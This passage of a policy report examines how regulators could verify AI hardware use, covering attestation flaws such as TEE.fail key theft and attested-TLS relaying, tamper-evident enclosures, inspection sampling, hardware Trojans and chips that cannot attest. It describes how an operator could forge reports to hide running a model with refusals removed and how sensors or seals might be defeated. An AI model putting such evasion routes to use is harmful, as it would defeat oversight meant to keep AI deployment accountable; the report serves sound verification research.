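| What the processor should prevent | Software attack | Physical attack, standard mode | Physical attack, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading protected memory | Yes | Partly | Partly |
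| Altering it | Yes | No | Partly |
| Putting back old contents | Yes | No | No |

The second row matters most to a verifier, and in the standard mode Intel offers no protection against a physical attacker who alters memory.

### Signing keys in the owner's hands

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server. According to a news report that Schneier quotes, it also requires control of the server's operating system and takes three minutes. An operator already has this access, which an outsider would struggle to get.

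The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted cryptographic keys from both Intel's and AMD's TEEs, including, in some cases, secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With stolen attestation keys, they could also pass NVIDIA's GPU checks while running AI workloads without TEE protection.

The damage differs by chipmaker. Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that an attacker can take the attestation key on Intel's TDX and its older SGX, and then forge reports. On AMD's processors, the attack exposes secrets inside the virtual machine. An operator could use that to read a regulator's hidden test questions, but the attack does not by itself let them forge a report.

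An operator with a stolen Intel key could sign a report containing the measurement of approved serving software and the root hash of an approved model, while running a version of the model with refusals removed on an unprotected GPU. The report would match the public log because anyone can copy the correct values from it.

If the verifier required a different chip identity for each server, an operator with eight GPUs per server would need 1,250 keys to fake reports for 10,000 GPUs. A project of that size would involve many people, and one of them might reveal it. But a fine-tune that removes a model's refusals can fit on a single server, so hiding it may take only one key.

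Intel had a better answer to an older finding by the researcher Mark Ermolov, who had read out an SGX root key from a cheap Intel processor. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel replied that it had discontinued the chip years earlier and that Ermolov had relied on flaws with patches available since 2017. Two attacks from shortly before TEE.fail, Wiretap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail works on current servers with every update installed.

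### A genuine report from the wrong machine

An attacker does not always need the chip's key. Customers usually reach a TEE through TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In attested TLS, the machine sends its attestation report during connection setup to show that the encrypted channel ends inside the TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research in which seven ways of tying the report to the connection all failed.

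*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) models the seven methods in ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks. With every method, an attacker could make a client connected to one machine accept a report from another. The attack needs no physical access to the server. A companion paper, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), covers a related attack that diverts a connection to a different server.

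An operator could use this weakness to keep one clean machine for producing reports and route the verifier's connection to another. To prevent this, Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the connection is established.

The makers of the affected software have responded unevenly. Cocos AI, whose product is listed in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*), published a security notice in March 2026. Privasys switched to the recommended method in September. Edgeless Systems published notices in July and August, but Sardar and colleagues still listed its Contrast product as vulnerable in September, along with Meta's AI system.

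*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a reply from the confidential-computing company Anjuna, accepts the finding but objects to headlines about a broken trust mechanism. Anjuna argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. This is a fair defence, and it means new software can fix the problem.

Researchers do not yet agree on the best fix. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes tying the report to a public value the server creates for each connection, after software in the protected machine confirms the value belongs to one of its own active connections. Sardar and colleagues argue that a sound link must include a secret shared by both ends. Because the 2026 proposal uses a public value, its security depends heavily on the local confirmation.

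### Flaws in the trusted code

Attestation handles ordinary bugs in the chip maker's code better than it handles other failures. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists five rounds of security updates for its TEEs between February 2024 and February 2026. The latest concerns the TDX module, the code that isolates confidential virtual machines from the host. An operator can install the new module without replacing hardware, and sometimes without a restart. The machine's attestation reports then show the new version, so a verifier can reject machines that lack it.

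The verifier has to request the "early" version of Intel's reference data, though. Intel disclosed the latest flaws on 10 February 2026 and made updated data available in that version the same day. Verifiers who use the default will not receive it until 10 February 2027. The delay probably helps cloud companies schedule their updates, but it also lets a dishonest operator leave a publicly known flaw unpatched and still pass as up to date.

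### What patches and revocation can repair

| What fails | Example | Repair | What revocation achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the chip's key | TEE.fail | New processors with different memory encryption | Blocks stolen keys that someone has reported |
| Link between report and machine | Attested TLS | New software | Little, because the report and its key are genuine |
| Trusted code | TDX module flaws | A software or firmware update | New reference values do the work instead, by excluding old versions |

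A chip maker revokes a key by putting its certificate on a public list, and verifiers then stop accepting it. This works only if someone knows the key has leaked, and an operator who extracts a key from its own server has no reason to tell anyone. A verifier might notice one chip identity in two places at once, but an operator who uses the key only to lie about the machine it came from creates no such duplicate.

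The theft may also happen before the verifier is involved. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's user forum, Elod asked what to do about second-hand processors whose keys someone might have copied months or years before installation. Elod posted anonymously and was not reporting an actual case, but the worry is sound because locking the server room afterwards does not undo the copying.

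Changing the keys helps a little. Sakurai notes that attestation keys change with each update to the trusted code, so a stolen key eventually goes out of date. But an owner with continued access could extract the new one. Intel could instead revoke every key on the affected processors, but these include its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6, so verifiers would have few Intel servers left to rely on.

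Official severity scores are a poor guide when the operator owns the machine. In Sardar and colleagues' comparison of several flaws, the redirection flaw scores 7.5 on the standard scale from 0 to 10, while TEE.fail has no score because it never received an entry in the vulnerability database. Ranking the redirection flaw higher makes sense for customers of a well-guarded cloud, but TEE.fail is much worse for a verifier who suspects the owner, since no available update fixes it.

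### Lists of guarded sites

Until better processors arrive, the main defence is to accept attestation reports only from machines in places where nobody can tamper with them. However, as Rezabek and colleagues point out, ordinary attestation certifies what code is running but not where.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor adds the missing information with a second certificate:

1. The organisation that manages a machine reads the processor's unique identity from its attestation evidence.
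2. It signs a certificate for that identity with its own key.
3. A verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the identity in the report matches the one in the certificate.

A report from an attacker's own server would fail the last step, even if the attacker had stolen that server's key. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. Sakurai argues that the check also counters redirection, but this argument depends on excluding keys leaked through faulty software, a case that Sardar and colleagues include.

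AMD and Intel have similar schemes. AMD can issue special signing keys to registered cloud companies. Intel's version is a signed statement of who owns a processor. The statement has no revocation mechanism of its own, and Intel's tool makes it valid for five years by default. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), who specify it in the draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, recommend shorter periods and warn that the statement is only as trustworthy as its signer.

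These measures work against an outsider posing as a reputable cloud company, but not against the company itself. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, and Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party. If a developer under examination signed the certificates for its own building, they would provide no independent assurance.

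The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what a regulator would want. According to Sakurai, several independent organisations jointly keep its public register of processors and their locations. Members physically witness a machine before it joins, attach tamper-evident radio tags, and take a majority vote. Sakurai considers this costly compared with TEE Anchor, but the people who judge the machine do not work for its operator. A regulator could run a similar register with its own inspectors. It would still have to know what happened to each processor before registration and what the operator's staff did after the witnesses left, which would require seals, enclosures and repeated inspections.

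### Stronger encryption and joint reports

Better memory encryption would address TEE.fail more directly. Intel's desktop version of SGX had it and resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued that version partly because of its poor performance. Server processors would need a redesigned encryption engine, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers waiting for one unrealistic.

Intel already offers a stronger mode, but it takes up memory space normally used for error correction, which makes the machine less reliable, and it still protects secrecy only partly. Intel also suggests that programs vary sensitive data each time they write it, which improves protection but uses more memory. A verifier could require approved serving software to do this, although it would not protect Intel's own code.

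For AI workloads, the processor's report and the GPU's report also need to come from the same machine. TEE.fail's success against NVIDIA's checks shows the danger of accepting a genuine GPU report alongside a false processor report. Intel's *Platform Security Report* (2026) advertises TDX Connect as end-to-end protection for AI, but its protection against forgery depends on which chip attests to the connection. If only the processor does, an operator with the processor's key could forge that attestation too. If the GPU also signs the processor's identity, the operator would need the GPU's key as well.

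### An operator that can compel the vendor

A state that can direct the chip's vendor does not need to extract any keys. Sakurai writes that the vendor knows either a chip's attestation key or the secret behind it. The state could therefore obtain valid reports even for a machine that did not exist.

A patch can't fix this, because the chip is not at fault. Revocation doesn't help either, because the same vendor decides which certificates to revoke. A site register would expose a report from an invented processor, but not a false report in the name of a registered one. If the vendor published every certificate in a public log, that would expose a newly certified key, but not a copy of an existing key. Requiring reports from two vendors would help only if no single government could compel both, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies.

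None of the published failures involves a compelled vendor, but this offers little reassurance, because a verifier could not distinguish a report produced with a compelled vendor's help from an accurate one. Some governments already treat dependence on suppliers as a limit of the technology. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty", in a statement that Sardar and colleagues quote.

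Better memory encryption would therefore help some parties to an agreement more than others. An American verifier checking Chinese-owned machines would worry mainly about extracted keys, and better encryption would reduce that worry. A Chinese verifier checking an American developer would still face the possibility that the US government had ordered the signature.

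## Enclosures and inspections against operators with physical access

A verifier who cannot rely on a chip to keep its key secret from its owner can try to limit the owner's physical access to the chip. The TEE.fail attack needs only cheap equipment, but that equipment must be attached to the server. A housing that nobody can open undetected would make this much harder. Security engineers have built such housings for small devices for decades, but accelerators are much harder to enclose.

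### Seals, meshes and key erasure

Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for devices that store cryptographic keys, treats tamper resistance, evidence, detection and response as separate protections. One small device has a coat of epoxy resin inside a sealed case. The resin resists tampering and would also show marks, but Entrust does not count it as tamper evidence because nobody can inspect it without breaking the seal. Similarly, marks of tampering on an AI server help a verifier only if inspectors can see them.

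The simplest evidence comes from a seal that the operator cannot copy. Such a seal might hold reflective particles that settle at random in clear resin. The inspector photographs the pattern when closing the housing and compares it with the seal at the next visit. Anyone who broke the seal would have to put every particle back in place to avoid detection. However, Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War designs, and suggest combining seals with round-the-clock cameras. Most data centres already have cameras, but the verifier would need a video feed that the operator could not edit.

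Active sensors can detect an intrusion as it happens. In a common design, a thin conductor runs back and forth through the wall of the housing, and a circuit measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts or displaces the conductor changes the reading. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* (Halak et al.) lists other sensors for light, temperature, voltage, pressure and probes, each suited to a particular attack. A housing can also monitor how radio waves travel inside it, since an inserted probe disturbs them. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of one such prototype used only metal probes. A battery keeps the sensors working if the operator cuts the power.

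A physically unclonable function, or PUF, needs no battery. It derives a secret key from small manufacturing differences, such as the exact electrical properties of the mesh in the wall. The device measures the mesh again each time it needs the key. If someone has drilled through the mesh, the measurements no longer produce the right key, and the device cannot sign reports. But the measurement can take seconds, and the device must respond to some attacks within milliseconds. While in use, the key also passes through ordinary circuits, where an attacker might read it.

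When a sensor detects an intrusion, the usual response is to erase the keys. This stops the chip from signing false reports if the erasure finishes before the attacker reads the key, but the accelerator can still compute. An operator who wants an unsafe model more than a valid report might accept losing the key, so some designs also disable the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests erasing a key that the GPU needs to start up, blowing fuses, or deleting calibration values. It also recommends several protections that monitor and trigger one another. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the response circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

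### Certified security modules

Hardware security modules, which banks and certificate authorities use to protect their most important keys, are the best working precedent. A US government standard, FIPS 140-3, sets four levels of security for them, with stricter physical requirements at each level. Accredited laboratories test samples of each product, including its physical protection, interfaces, user authentication, key handling and self-tests.

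| Level | Main physical requirements | What an intruder faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-quality parts | Little to stop or reveal an intrusion |
| 2 | An opaque coating or case, with seals or other evidence of tampering | Visible marks |
| 3 | A strong housing, key erasure when someone opens a cover, and protection or testing against abnormal temperature and voltage | Loss of the keys on opening a cover, but perhaps not on cutting through a wall |
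| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that trigger key erasure, active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and defences against deliberately induced faults | Loss of the keys on breaking in from any direction |

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a level 4 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no publicly known break of these devices, but were unsure how well they would resist an attack by a state. The makers publish little about the devices' defences, which makes an attack harder but also gives a foreign verifier little to examine.

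A strong housing does not protect against mistakes in the software inside it. In 2001, researchers at Cambridge extracted keys from an older IBM module by exploiting a flaw in its software, without breaking into the housing.

Attaching a certified module to an ordinary AI server would not show a verifier what the server is running. The module would keep its own key safe, but it would sign whatever the server sent it, including the hash of an approved model that the server was not running. For the signatures to be reliable evidence of the accelerator's work, the protection has to extend to the accelerator and the path between it and the module.

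### Heat, cables and repairs

A security module on a plug-in card typically uses a few tens of watts, so its maker can cover it in resin and let the heat escape through the case. One B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts. Eight of them give off up to 9.6 kilowatts, and 72 chips at the same power would give off about 86 kilowatts.

At this power, even a thin protective layer can be too much insulation. Suppose someone puts a plastic film with a conductive mesh, 0.2 millimetres thick, between a 1,200-watt chip and its cooler. If the chip's surface is 16 square centimetres and the film conducts heat about as well as ordinary plastic, then

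temperature difference = heat × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

1,200 × 0.0002 ÷ (0.2 × 0.0016) = 750 °C

The chip would fail long before it got that hot. A layer in this position has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The alternative is to put the cooler inside the housing and get the heat out through the wall.

Air cooling requires holes in the enclosure, which an attacker could use. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam, so that air gets through but nobody can see or reach straight in, and using radio sensors to detect changes in the foam. With liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside and transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary. Liquid cooling also makes the server smaller, which would leave less surface to protect. The liquid-cooled version of Supermicro's eight-GPU B300 server is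 half as tall as the air-cooled one.

A security module exchanges short messages with the outside, whereas the GPUs in Supermicro's server communicate at 1.8 terabytes a second. Any link that leaves the housing has to be fast, and it has to be encrypted because an attacker could otherwise tap it without touching the housing.

Repairs are probably the most awkward problem, because every repair gives the operator an excuse to open the housing. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, or at most 363. At that rate, an eight-GPU server would have about 1.2 faults a year and a 72-GPU rack about 11. Many faults need only a restart, so these figures are an upper limit on how often someone would have to open a housing.

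False alarms also matter, because even rare ones add up across many servers. An operator with 100,000 accelerators in eight-GPU servers has 12,500 housings. If each housing averaged one false alarm a century, the operator would have 125 a year. That is tolerable if each alarm prompts an inspection, but if each one destroys the server, the operator would lose 1,000 accelerators a year.

### Where flexHEG could put the boundary

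FlexHEG's designers have not settled on an enclosure size. Smaller enclosures expose less surface to attack, but larger ones are quicker to design because they depend less on the details of the accelerator.

| Boundary | What it encloses | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The accelerator chip, perhaps with the memory beside it | Tampering takes advanced tools, such as a focused ion beam, and the protection can start early in the supply chain | The heat has to cross the boundary, and the designers need the chip maker's help |
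| Board | One accelerator with its memory and guarantee processor | A single repair affects one accelerator | The fast links to other accelerators leave the enclosure |
| Server | Several accelerators, usually with their main processors | It fits standard dimensions, and the links between these accelerators stay inside | One break-in exposes every chip in the server |
| Rack | Dozens of accelerators and the switches between them | Most of the fastest links stay inside | The large surface has more room for flaws, and something inside often needs repair |

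A server-level enclosure could also strengthen attestation by protecting both the accelerator and the main processor. TEE.fail extracts keys from the main processor by attacking its memory connection, and an enclosure around only the accelerator would leave that processor exposed. With chip-level protection, an attacker might also target the connections between the pieces of silicon that make up an accelerator.

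The boundaries can be nested. If a protected chip is inside a protected server, an attacker has to get through the server's enclosure before bringing precise tools near the chip's.

An operator could avoid opening the enclosure for repairs by installing spare accelerators. If one in ten of the faults estimated above permanently disabled an accelerator, a 72-GPU rack would lose five or six in five years, so it would need about 8% more accelerators as spares. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the acceptable extra cost is 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it and 20% with high-level support. This approach would therefore need strong political backing or more reliable hardware. It also works better in NVIDIA's racks, where GPUs communicate through switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

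### Early prototypes

Public evidence on enclosures for AI hardware consists mostly of product descriptions and plans. The start-up TamperSec develops them commercially. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that its product prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, but gave no test results. At BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, a speaker showed a way to physically destroy a GPU when a sensor detects tampering. The speaker described the method as ready for immediate use, but a verifier would need to know how often the sensor misses an intrusion or destroys a GPU by mistake.

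Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more informative test. The company plans to add verification hardware to two servers with eight H100s each and have an independent team try to defeat it. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the attackers succeed. The test covers three claims about the servers' use, including where they run. Two servers are enough to reveal a flaw in the design, but too few to measure repairs and false alarms across a data centre.

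AI companies have their own reasons to pay for some of this work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting valuable models, calls for shielded racks and for accelerators that stay secure under physical attack. It is meant to keep outsiders from stealing weights, so the company could keep the right to open the racks and receive the alarms itself. Oversight would require the alarms to reach the verifier as well.

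### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors cannot examine every housing all the time, so they would examine a random sample. The odds follow the same rule as spot checks on blocks of a training run. With n inspections and a share f of the enclosures compromised,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Compromised enclosures | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
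|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |

The formula assumes that there are many enclosures and that inspectors recognise every case of tampering. If inspectors recognise only half of the cases, the 95% in the first row falls to 78%.

Like Shavit's chip inspections, these inspections work much better for enforcing a limit on large training runs than a limit on fine-tuning, which usually takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training and may need only one server. If one of an operator's 12,500 servers is compromised, inspecting 300 of them gives a 2.4% chance of including it. Inspectors would have to examine 11,875 servers for a 95% chance.

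Repeated inspections help because a broken seal stays broken after the fine-tune has finished. If inspectors examined 300 servers every month, they would have about a 25% chance of finding the compromised one within a year. The operator could still avoid detection by replacing the server or reporting it lost. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to limit its tampering to a few devices that could plausibly be missing. The verifier therefore has to record every server that leaves and treat unexplained losses as possible violations.

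If tampering requires the operator to take a server out of service, inspectors could do better than the monthly sample by examining every server that has just returned from an interruption. At the fault rate in Llama 3's training, 12,500 servers would require up to about 1,300 inspections a month. That is over four times as many as in the monthly sample, but they would very probably include the compromised server.

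Petrie and Aarne suggest a cheaper way to watch every machine: each accelerator frequently sends an "all OK" signal, and inspectors investigate if a signal stops. A single compromised server would then be as easy to notice as a hundred. But this relies on the sensors inside the enclosure, and an operator who learns to deceive them on one server can keep its signal going during the fine-tune.

### Checking the chip inside

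An enclosure cannot protect against a hardware Trojan, a hidden change to a chip's circuits made before the chip was enclosed. A Trojan could make the chip's secret keys predictable, letting whoever planted it forge reports without opening the enclosure. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture. A Trojan in the design would affect every chip made from it, however well the operator's site was guarded.

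Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues wrote in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (2023), a study funded by Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in the wild. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful Trojan would be very hard to find. They also found that no formal process existed for showing that a chip's supply chain was trustworthy.

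To check for changes made in the factory, a laboratory can take a chip apart:

1. Inspectors pick finished chips at random.
2. The laboratory removes one layer at a time and photographs the circuits with an electron microscope.
3. Software compares the images with the design files.
4. Engineers investigate every difference.

Puschner and colleagues tried this on chips from four generations of manufacturing technology. One team introduced 40 small differences between the design files and the chips, and another team found 37. The three it missed were all on the most advanced chip, which used 28-nanometre technology. Today's accelerators have much finer features. Baker and colleagues worry that the work may be too slow for chips with as many as 100 layers. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum discussion, quotes Puschner and colleagues as saying that X-ray scanning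 looks more promising for the future and would not destroy the chip.

Sampling works well against Trojans added by changing the masks from which a factory prints a circuit. The change appears in every chip made from those masks, so one thorough examination could reveal it. Sampling works poorly if someone swaps the silicon in a few packages after manufacture, because the odds of finding it are the same as for a single compromised server.

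Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, draw on that survey to explain why. Besides swapping silicon, an attacker can alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or hide a Trojan in a circuit design that the chip maker buys from another company. In the last case, the finished chip matches its design files. A software update cannot repair any of these changes. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a system in which neither side has to trust the other's processors.

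Baker and colleagues stress that the verifier must check the design itself for backdoors and confirm that the chip matches it. This is hardly feasible for a whole accelerator, which contains trade secrets and, in the H100's case, 80 billion transistors. It is more realistic for a small security core with a published design. A guarantee processor could build on open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes limited precedent for a fast processor that rival parties both trust.

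Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to depend less on any one chip. The security functions could run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Its regular structure makes it easier to inspect, and its owner can rearrange the configuration so that a Trojan planted in advance is unlikely to work. Alternatively, three processors from different makers could perform the same checks and decide by majority vote. A single compromised processor could not approve a false record on its own, though Petrie and Aarne warn that adding more processors may make sabotage easier.

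Neither measure protects the keys if the maker copies them in the factory. Rival governments could each watch the chips being made and publish their own list of the chips' public keys, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for agreements between states. If the lists disagreed, outsiders would know that someone had added or replaced a key. The lists would not reveal a copied private key, so the observers would also have to see how the factory creates keys, or have each chip create its own private key and never release it.

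Ilhan and colleagues propose concentrating this effort on the most critical chips and having neutral organisations inspect the factories, with ways to share evidence without revealing trade secrets. Inspectors would also have to check the enclosures. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that helps design them could add a subtle weakness, such as vulnerability to a particular laser attack, and later exploit it on its own machines.

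### Tamper-proofing or tamper evidence

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari argues that governance hardware needs to reveal tampering but not necessarily prevent it, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on detecting violations. He says breaking the hardware should cost companies and well-funded criminal groups more than following the rules, and tampering by states should leave traces that inspectors can find. His main reason is that even a state with excellent laboratories could not economically modify thousands of chips one by one. He considers a Trojan planted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because it spreads to a whole production run.

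Tamper evidence is also more achievable than tamper-proofing. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data centres would take two to ten person-years. They think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, so a treaty that required tamper-proof hardware might never take effect. A government may also accept seals on its machines more readily than a device that can permanently disable them.

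Ansari's argument is strong for large training runs but much weaker for removing safeguards, because an attack too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips may still be worth carrying out on one server. Evidence from an annual inspection may also come too late, because an operator might need the unsafe model for only a few weeks.

The threat of discovery also deters only operators who want to keep a violation secret. A state that openly leaves an agreement can break every seal and keep using the accelerators. Petrie and Aarne would therefore use tamper evidence to verify what an operator has done, and reserve enclosures that disable the chip for agreements that must also prevent future use.

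For fine-tunes, the best compromise is probably an enclosure that reports continuously and triggers an inspection when its signal stops. It would cover every server without destroying hardware after a false alarm. Its effectiveness would depend on the cost to a state of deceiving the sensors on one server, and Petrie and Aarne say the cost of defeating one enclosure is difficult to estimate.

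## Accelerators that cannot or will not attest

A signed report or a sealed housing can help a verifier only if the chip can sign reports and its owner allows it to. By a rough count, 40% of the computing power of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 was in chip models with no dependable way to attest. Most of the rest could attest but probably did not. These gaps matter more for removing a model's safeguards, which may need only one server, than for large training runs, which need thousands of chips.

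### What the sales data show

The best public count of chip sales comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates them from companies' revenue, prices and disclosures. Its *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

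NVIDIA's share is over 60%, according to Epoch AI, which makes about 12 million. Counting the chips gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had shipped 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. A Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s, so

4.3 million + 2.54 million × 2.5 ≈ 10.7 million

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures of 4 million and 3 million, which would make the total 11.5 million. Neither total includes the versions made for China or the last two months' sales.

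The table counts only NVIDIA's chips from the H100 onwards as able to attest. That may slightly understate what some AMD and Amazon hardware can do, but *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* describes most accelerators other than the H100 as lacking a TEE.

| Chips sold by the end of 2025 | Can they attest? | Millions of H100-equivalents | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
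| NVIDIA H100 and later | Yes, if the owner switches it on | About 12 | 60% of 20 million |
| Google TPUs and AMD GPUs | No | About 6 | What is left after the other rows |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No | About 1 | 1.4 million Trainium2 chips ÷ 1.5, plus some older chips |
| Huawei Ascend | Doubtful | 0.7 | 0.18 million in 2024 + 0.53 million in 2025 |
| NVIDIA A100 and A800 | No | 0.3 | About 1 million chips × 0.32 |
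| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | Doubtful | 0.04 | 135,000 chips × 0.26 |

The A100 figure is especially rough. NVIDIA's revenue from AI computing was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, when the A100 dominated its sales. At $10,000 to $15,000 each, that would be about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. Some of that revenue came from early H100s, but NVIDIA also sold A100s before and after that year.

The Google and AMD row is the most uncertain. If NVIDIA's share were 65%, that row would fall from 6 million to 5 million. But Epoch AI leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups, which it thinks make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, or up to about 2 million H100-equivalents. The total for chips without dependable attestation is therefore between 7 and 10 million. Estimates for a single maker can be much less accurate. Epoch AI first estimated Amazon's Trainium2 total at 2.5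 million chips, and Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million.

Sales data don't show how many of NVIDIA's 12 million H100-equivalents run in confidential mode. Dhar and colleagues wrote that only a small fraction of rentable machines had a TEE. A company that runs its own models on its own GPUs has little reason to accept the slowdown from confidential mode. If 5% of NVIDIA's chips ran in this mode, that would be 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the world total, and the true figure could well be lower.

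### A gap that is still growing

The problem extends to new hardware. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Google did not announce its first TPU system with confidential computing until that November, though some recent TPUs might gain the feature if Google rebuilt the servers around them. The chips shipped that quarter provide 2 million H100-equivalents, a third of what Google and AMD together had sold by the end of 2025.

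NVIDIA's share will not move quickly to its newest designs either. According to Epoch AI, the company had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

The verifier would at least know where most of these chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It found that Google owned the most, mainly because of its TPUs, which cannot attest.

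Gaming cards are harder to trace, and Epoch AI does not count them. In the year to January 2025, data-centre products brought in $115.3 billion of NVIDIA's $130.5 billion revenue, leaving roughly $15 billion from everything else. If that had all come from gaming cards at $500 each, NVIDIA would have sold about 30 million of them that year. Most would be poor substitutes for an H100, but two cards with 24 GB of memory each could hold the 43 GB needed to fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model in 4-bit form.

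Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, think an international agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They accept that malicious actors would probably still find small amounts of unregistered computing power, but argue that this would not stop an agreement from governing the most powerful models. That argument is reasonable for training those models from scratch but weak for fine-tuning, particularly of a model whose weights anyone can download.

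### Chinese accelerators

Huawei makes most of China's domestic AI chips. Epoch AI's best estimate is 450,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, but analysts disagree about how many of the 2025 chips were the newer 910C. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, projected 653,000 of them and 152,000 of the older 910B. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. At the computing power that Epoch AI's estimates imply for each chip, Bernstein's figures give

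350,000 × 0.35 + 350,000 × 0.77 ≈ 390,000 H100-equivalents

which is about a quarter below Epoch AI's 530,000. The US Commerce Department gave a much lower number, 200,000 Ascend chips in total, though it may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

Cambricon's annual report allows a firmer estimate of about 25,000 Siyuan 590 chips in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. The company reportedly aimed for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Epoch AI does not track Hygon, another Chinese maker, so the table omits any Hygon accelerators, along with those from other small makers.

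There is less evidence about attestation. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced some form of confidential computing for AI chips, citing a 2024 paper led by Aritra Dhar of Huawei's research centre in Zurich. That paper describes a research design, which is weak evidence that the Ascend chips already in data centres can sign a report that an outsider could check. Until Cambricon and Hygon demonstrate that their accelerators can do this, a verifier should assume they cannot.

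If these chips did attest, the root key would normally belong to the maker. That would help China's regulator check a Chinese AI company, because the regulator can put pressure on Huawei and the company probably cannot. An American verifier would have the same problem with an Ascend as a Chinese verifier has with an H100, since the other side's government could order the maker to sign false attestations.

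Much of China's computing power nevertheless comes from NVIDIA. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Huawei and Cambricon account for about 0.75 million of this, and the H20, a weaker NVIDIA chip designed for China, for 0.22 million. The rest were presumably mostly A800s and H800s, which NVIDIA could sell there until October 2023. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips adds 0.66 million. Chips whose root keys belong to an American company would then make up over half of the total of about 1.9 million.

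(Estimates that include foreign cloud services are higher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents by estimating demand, close to a colleague's 2.7 million from counting supply.)

### Chips that went somewhere else

Smuggled chips are mostly recent NVIDIA models, which the table lists as able to attest. Their owners have good reason to avoid attestation, because a report would identify the chip and a check against NVIDIA's online services could help show where it had gone. If NVIDIA learned that a chip had been smuggled, it could revoke the chip's certificate. The chip would then fail attestation but could still run a model.

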